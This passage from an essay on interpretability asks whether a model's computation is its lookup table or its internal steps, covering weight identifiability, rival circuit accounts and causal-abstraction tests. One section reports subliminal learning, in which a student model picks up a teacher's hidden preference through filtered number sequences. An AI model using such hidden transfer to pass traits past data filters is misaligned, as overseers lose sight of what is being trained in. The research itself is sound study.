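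The skulls are good evidence that networks with nearly identical tables can respond very differently to changes in their weights. Kumar and colleagues suspect that networks like the trained copy, including large language models, will also be worse at learning and at creative work, but varying the weights of a network that draws a skull doesn't test that. One of their examples from language models involves only outputs. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. They infer that it used different mechanisms for the two sums, but a lookup table would already include the wrong answers.

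### Traits that pass between models

An experiment by Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) also seems to show that weights matter beyond outputs. They gave a language model, the teacher, a preference for a certain animal, such as owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the animal and trained a second model, the student, on the sequences. The student came to prefer the animal too, an effect they call *subliminal learning*. The effect did not occur when the two models had started from independently chosen weights. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), Cloud and colleagues' mathematical explanation is that, under suitable conditions, if the teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student on any of the teacher's outputs moves it in a direction aligned with the teacher.

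Two models with the same starting weights also have the same starting table, and models with different starting weights normally have different tables. Either difference could therefore explain why the trait fails to pass, so the experiment isn't a clean test of what weights add to the complete table. A clean test would use two students with identical tables and different weights, which an engineer could produce by rescaling the hidden units in one of them. If only one student then picked up the preference from the same training, the starting table couldn't be the reason.

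It is also unclear how much shared starting weights matter. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers didn't pass between two model families in either direction. But Tang and colleagues found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. The table gives their results for small Pythia models trained on number sequences. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

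| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The increase is in the probability that the student names the animal. Shared starting weights clearly help in these models, but they are not necessary. In the OLMo family, students with different starting weights and the same training text did slightly better than students with the same starting weights and different text. When students learned from the teacher's full next-token distributions instead of its numbers, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

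Part of the signal is also in the outputs. Tang and colleagues constructed number sequences that copied only how often the biased teacher began with each number, and these kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. So someone who studied the teacher's table closely could find some of what it passes on, but couldn't tell whether a given student would pick it up.

### A larger table

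People who think the input-output map is all a model computes can reply that the table could be extended to include the results of training. Each row would list a series of training examples, a training rule, an input, and the output the network would give after that training. The extended table would still be finite if the training had a maximum length, because computers store numbers to a limited precision. The networks with weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) would have different extended tables.

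The reply partly works, and its new rows still describe the network only from the outside. But anyone who gives it concedes that the original table left out some of what the weights determine. Defenders can say that they meant to describe only a model whose weights have stopped changing, and that how it would learn is a separate matter. That seems fair, since a frozen model never takes the training step. But they can't also say that the original table contains everything worth knowing about the model, given the case of the developer with the bilingual model.

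A table that also lists the results of training still doesn't predict what happens when someone changes a value inside the network. Take a third network with the second network's weights swapped, so that *a* = 0.1 and *w* = 10. The two networks start with the same slope, and each training step changes their weights in the same way, with the roles of *a* and *w* exchanged. Their slopes therefore stay equal however long training lasts, provided the weights stay positive. But if someone adds 1 to the hidden unit's value while the network is running on a positive input, the second network's output rises by 10 and the third's by 0.1.

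Defenders can add rows for this too, but those rows must mention the hidden unit. Anyone listing the effects of internal changes must first specify the parts and their possible values. For the equality network, the list would include what happens when *h*₃ and *h*₄ are held at unequal values. Geiger and colleagues think an explanation should let us answer questions about what would happen if things were different, and the larger table does this, one row at a time. That table now describes how the parts affect one another and the output, which is what people who think a computation includes its steps wanted to add. Defenders can still refuse to call those effects part of what the model computes, but they can no longer say that an account of the model can leave them out.

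## Whether the weights single out one account of the computation

The weights seem to describe a model more fully than its lookup table does, because they determine the complete table, while the table leaves open how the model would respond to training. For some networks, though, the outputs determine nearly everything about the weights. People who think a computation includes its steps often hope to read those steps off the weights, but one network's weights can fit many different algorithms. Whether the outputs determine the weights and whether the weights determine one algorithm are both questions of *identifiability*, that is, whether the available evidence fixes one answer.

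### From outputs to weights

In some networks, reordering hidden units and rescaling their weights are the only changes that the outputs can't reveal.

According to Grillo and Montúfar's *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026), Fefferman (1994) gave conditions under which the input-output map of a network with tanh units determines both its architecture and its weights, up to standard changes. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists those changes as reordering units and flipping signs. Tanh is a smooth S-shaped function with tanh(−*x*) = −tanh(*x*), so reversing the sign of every weight into a unit and every weight out of it leaves the network's output unchanged.

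Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved a similar result for many ReLU networks and gave a procedure for recovering the weights. A ReLU unit outputs 0 until its input becomes positive, so a network's output has a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. Suppose a network with one hidden unit computes *a* · max(0, *wx* + *b*), and its output is 0 up to *x* = 3 and then rises with a slope of 2. The unit must switch on at 3, and *aw* must be 2. The outputs are not enough to tell whether *a* is 2 and *w* is 1 or the reverse, because the two versions differ only by rescaling.

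With two inputs, the boundary where a first-layer unit switches on is a straight line. The boundary for a second-layer unit bends wherever it crosses a first-layer line, and the bend reveals the weights between the layers. For example, let two first-layer units output max(0, *x*₁) and max(0, *x*₂), and let a second-layer unit switch on when the first output plus twice the second exceeds 2. When *x*₁ is negative, only *x*₂ counts, and the boundary is level at *x*₂ = 1. Once *x*₁ is positive, the boundary has a slope of −1/2, which shows that the second-layer unit gives *x*₂ twice the weight of *x*₁.

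The procedure searches along lines for kinks, fits the straight boundaries first, and then follows the bent ones. Rolnick and Körding tried it on untrained networks and on networks trained to recognise digits or memorise 1,000 random points. It recovered first-layer weights very accurately and, in two-layer networks, most second-layer weights. Some weights cannot be recovered. For instance, if one unit is always off when the next is on, small changes to the weight between them never affect the output.

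Grillo and Montúfar show that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has networks whose map determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling. Small changes to the weights of these networks give other networks with the same property. But some architectures also have networks with no redundant units whose weights can vary continuously, in ways that go beyond rescaling, without changing the map.

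If we know that a device is a ReLU network of the right kind, its input-output map determines its hidden units, and so also what would happen if someone held one of them at 0. This helps people who identify the computation with the map, because the map then determines the steps it seemed to leave out.

However, the map doesn't establish that the device is a ReLU network. Another program could store a formula for each region between the kinks and look up the one for the region that contains the input. It would have the same map but no such hidden units. Even if the device is a ReLU network, its outputs don't fix the scale of its weights. The two networks with weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have the same outputs, even though they respond very differently to a training step.

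### Token inputs and transformers

Rolnick and Körding's procedure has to move an input by tiny amounts to find a kink, which nobody can do with tokens. For example, the functions max(0, *x*) and 2 · max(0, *x* − 0.5) have kinks in different places, and no rescaling turns one into the other. But if 0 and 1 are the only possible inputs, networks computing these functions have identical complete tables, since both functions give 0 at *x* = 0 and 1 at *x* = 1.

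The equality network has the same problem. It has 36 weights, but the weights of each of its eight hidden units can be rescaled without changing the network's output, which leaves 28 numbers to determine. Its table provides only 16 outputs, and in general 16 equations can't fix 28 unknowns. Grillo and Montúfar note that even for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, researchers only partly understand the case of binary inputs.

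For a large language model such as Pythia-12b, the complete table contains vastly more probabilities than the model has weights. If those probabilities are exact, the table might determine most of the weights, up to changes that never affect the outputs, but the theorems for real-valued inputs don't prove this. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and someone with access to the model could feed it lists that lie between those of two tokens, but the complete table has no rows for such inputs.

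Transformers also have their own symmetries. An attention layer uses two grids of weights, called queries and keys, to compute how much attention one token gives another, and only the product of the grids affects the result. Many pairs of grids have the same product, just as 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 both equal 12. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, proves that in a stack of simple attention layers, the input-output map nearly always determines these products (expressed in terms of the original input) and the combined effect of the remaining weights, but not the separate grids.

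The exceptions can be large. Suppose an early layer gives every token equal attention. It then replaces each token's numbers with the same average, so the later layers can only average identical lists, whatever their attention weights are. Konda points out that we then couldn't even tell whether a later layer's attention weights are all zero, however many inputs we tried.

Even where the map fixes the weights, the evidence for them can be very faint. For inputs close to zero, a polynomial approximates the output of such a stack. With the usual form of attention, the last layer's attention weights first affect terms of degree 3 in a one-layer stack, and terms of degree 7, 19 and 55 in stacks of two, three and four layers. A term of degree 55 is tiny for such inputs, so a measurement would have to be extremely precise to detect it.

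Konda's results assume that inputs are real-valued, that each layer has one attention calculation, and that every token can draw on every other. Ordinary language models use several attention calculations per layer, don't let a token draw on later tokens, and have other kinds of layers between the attention layers.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) finds that, under certain assumptions, if two models behave identically, the final layer of either can be converted into that of the other by mixing, stretching and shifting its numbers in a reversible way. This result doesn't establish what the models' earlier layers must share, and most of the steps happen in those layers. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) finds that observing activity in hidden layers on chosen inputs can make networks much easier to identify than observing outputs alone.

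### Many accounts of one small network

Someone with all the weights can calculate every number in a forward pass but still has to identify which algorithm the network is running. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether researchers' usual standards pick out a single explanation. They chose networks small enough for a computer to list and check every candidate explanation.

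One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, *a* and *b*, is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second false. Another checks whether only *a* is 1 and whether only *b* is 1, and outputs 1 if either is true.

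| *a*, *b* | At least one | Both | Only *a* | Only *b* | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithms produce the same outputs but differ in which intermediate values the network computes. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such formulas for XOR that could fit in a network of similar depth.

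They searched in two directions. First they looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR with everything else removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label its units as logical operations that fitted the units' activity. They found 45,543 such labellings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of units that could represent the algorithms' intermediate results. They tested each match with interchange interventions, as in the equality network. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 different ways to place them in the network.

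In networks trained on various logical operations, widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are undercounts, because the team tested only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

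One unit can have two correct labels. Suppose a unit's activity is 0 when inputs *a* and *b* are both 0, 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The activity shows whether at least one input is 1 if we set the threshold between 0 and 1, and whether both are if we set it between 1 and 2. The label "it adds *a* and *b*" covers both. Some of the thousands of accounts may therefore be partial descriptions of the same arithmetic, and two of the 85 circuits may differ by a single connection, so the counts probably overstate how much the accounts conflict. But an account on which the network first computes whether only *a* is 1 does conflict with one on which it first computes whether at least one input is 1, and accounts that conflict in this way passed the tests.

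Language models might have fewer accounts per task because they have to use the same units for many things. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical operations at once, the number of accounts fell as the number of operations rose from one to four, then levelled off. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. The team accepts that its toy networks differ drastically from language models, but thinks anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

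Preferring the simplest account doesn't solve the problem either. It did not single out one account in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they doubt that we should reject an entirely different account merely because it uses one more unit.

### Translations without limits

Tests of causal abstraction depend on a translation between a network and a simpler algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under the usual test almost any algorithm for a task matches almost any network that solves it.

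The proof needs five assumptions. The inputs must be countable, as text strings are. No two inputs may produce the same activity in any layer, and every layer must have some pattern of activity that leads to each possible output. The network must have enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, and it must perform the task correctly.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption, that every input produces its own pattern of activity. Because each pattern identifies its input, an unlimited translation can list the values that the algorithm's variables should have for each pattern. To carry out an intervention, it picks a pattern that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The translation becomes a kind of lookup table, and a different list would make it fit a different algorithm equally well. Sutter and colleagues describe such a match as a form of extreme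 overfitting.

The result doesn't apply to the equality network, which breaks the second assumption by giving some different inputs the same hidden activity. So even an unlimited translation can't match it to the rival circuit, which compares *x*₁ with *x*₃. When a network discards information, that can rule out some algorithms. This may not help much with transformers, since Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, an untrained transformer almost certainly keeps all its inputs distinct.

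The team also tried to find such translations in practice. They gave Pythia models sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks the name. Only the two largest of the four model sizes tested learned the task. Yet a flexible translation matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size before training, when their weights were random. Since a random network can't perform the task, the translation must have supplied most of the algorithm.

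When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear translations, such as rotations, the match instead improved during training roughly in step with the model's performance. They admit that they can't turn this result into a formal argument for linear translations. Some networks also store information in ways that linear translations miss, so a linear test can overlook an algorithm that the network implements. But researchers who relax the restriction need another way to keep the test from passing every algorithm.

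### Choosing an account by what it predicts

Geiger and colleagues accept the proof and keep their permissive definition, but they think a network may implement an algorithm in this minimal sense without the algorithm explaining much. A good explanation also has to help us predict how the system will handle new inputs or further training.

They give the example of a child who can do the equality task with shapes in one pair and faces in the other. If she follows the three-gate algorithm, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, she was probably doing something narrower. For language models, they cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear translations to find an algorithm's variables inside a model and then predicted the model's behaviour on altered versions of a task. For example, an altered version of a task about whether a price lies between two numbers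 might give the price in Turkish lira.

This reply rules out some bad matches. When Sutter and colleagues tested a learned translation on sentences with names that were not in its training data, it failed. But the perfect scores for random networks also came from held-out sentences, which used familiar names. Requiring a translation to work on new inputs is therefore a weak test unless the requirement specifies how new the inputs have to be.

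The reply doesn't guarantee a single answer either. XOR has only four inputs, and every correct algorithm for it gives the same four outputs, so predictions about outputs can't distinguish these algorithms. The same is true for larger tasks when two algorithms are correct on all inputs. Experiments with further training might distinguish some of them, but two accounts could also predict those results equally well. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on translations to vary with the system and the task, and so with what we want to explain.

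They also concede that if we want to explain one precisely specified input-output mapping, in one system at one time, it is hard to see how we could ask for more than their permissive definition provides. A frozen model with a complete table comes close to that case, because the table leaves no unobserved inputs to predict. Requiring generalisation helps because people have only a sampled table or care about what the model would do after more training.

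### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, published in March 2026, Sun and Toneva proposed avoiding part of the problem by asking whether two models share an interpretation without first stating what it is. By an interpretation they mean a high-level algorithm described at a chosen level of detail. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

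Nobody can check every model, so they sample. They alter parts of a model that don't affect how it does the task, which gives variants that should share its interpretation. They then measure how well a linear translation converts one model's hidden activity into another's. If two models work in the same way, each should be about as close to the other as to its own variants. Every trial makes one such comparison for each model and counts how often the model is closer to its own variant. With *s* as the total count over *n* trials, the score is

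1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

If both models are always closer to their own variants, *s*/*n* is 2 and the score is 0. If each is closer to its own variant half the time, *s*/*n* and the score are both 1.

Sun and Toneva first tested transformers whose methods they already knew. They wrote six by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They then made 100 variants of each. Models with the same interpretation scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. All the models were at least 96% accurate, so comparing only their outputs would have revealed little about these differences.

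Sun and Toneva then tested the method on GPT-2 and Pythia models, using the task with names. Earlier researchers had found that the two families solve this task with different circuits. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. The method also matched a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights to one with 160 million, which suggests researchers could study the small model to learn about the large one. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

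A third test compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it names parts of speech, such as answering "adjective" for "fluffy". The average score over all tokens was 0.48. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which fits the idea that predicting those tokens depends mostly on grammar.

These results are good evidence that models can differ in method in stable, measurable ways, even when nobody has settled how to describe the methods. But the procedure measures similarity with linear translations, so it might miss a shared method that two models store differently. Using it also requires knowing which parts of a model don't matter for the task. For the task with names, Sun and Toneva took this information from earlier circuit studies, but Méloux and colleagues have shown that several circuits can pass the same test.

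Their definition doesn't remove the conflicts in the XOR network. Someone could build a network with separate units for "only *a*" and "only *b*" that fits one algorithm but, under a strict enough translation, not the other, so the two algorithms would still count as different interpretations.

### What each side can still claim

People who think a computation includes its steps can no longer say that a model's weights single out one algorithm, but they can still say that the weights determine what happens at every step and after every intervention. Switching off a given unit in the XOR network has the same effect whichever of the 45,702 accounts someone prefers. If they want a simpler algorithm than the full arithmetic, they have to state which translations they allow and defend that choice, for instance by showing that the resulting account predicts how the model handles new inputs.

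If the weights support more than one account of the computation, that is less of a problem for people who look for learned patterns. Dennett allowed that the same data can contain several real patterns, and an account that fits well can be useful even if it isn't the only one.

The table is compatible with every correct algorithm that the weights allow, and also with some that they rule out, such as the rival to the equality circuit. The weights also determine how a model would respond to a training step, whichever algorithm anyone chooses to describe it. So even if the weights don't determine a single algorithm, it doesn't follow that there is no fact about the algorithm and only the map remains, as someone who identifies the computation with the map might argue.

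A frozen model running on a given system has only one map, which is an advantage because nobody has to choose between rival versions. But being unique isn't enough to make the table the right account. The full record of the model's multiplications and additions is also unique, and few people would accept it as a good account of what the model computes.
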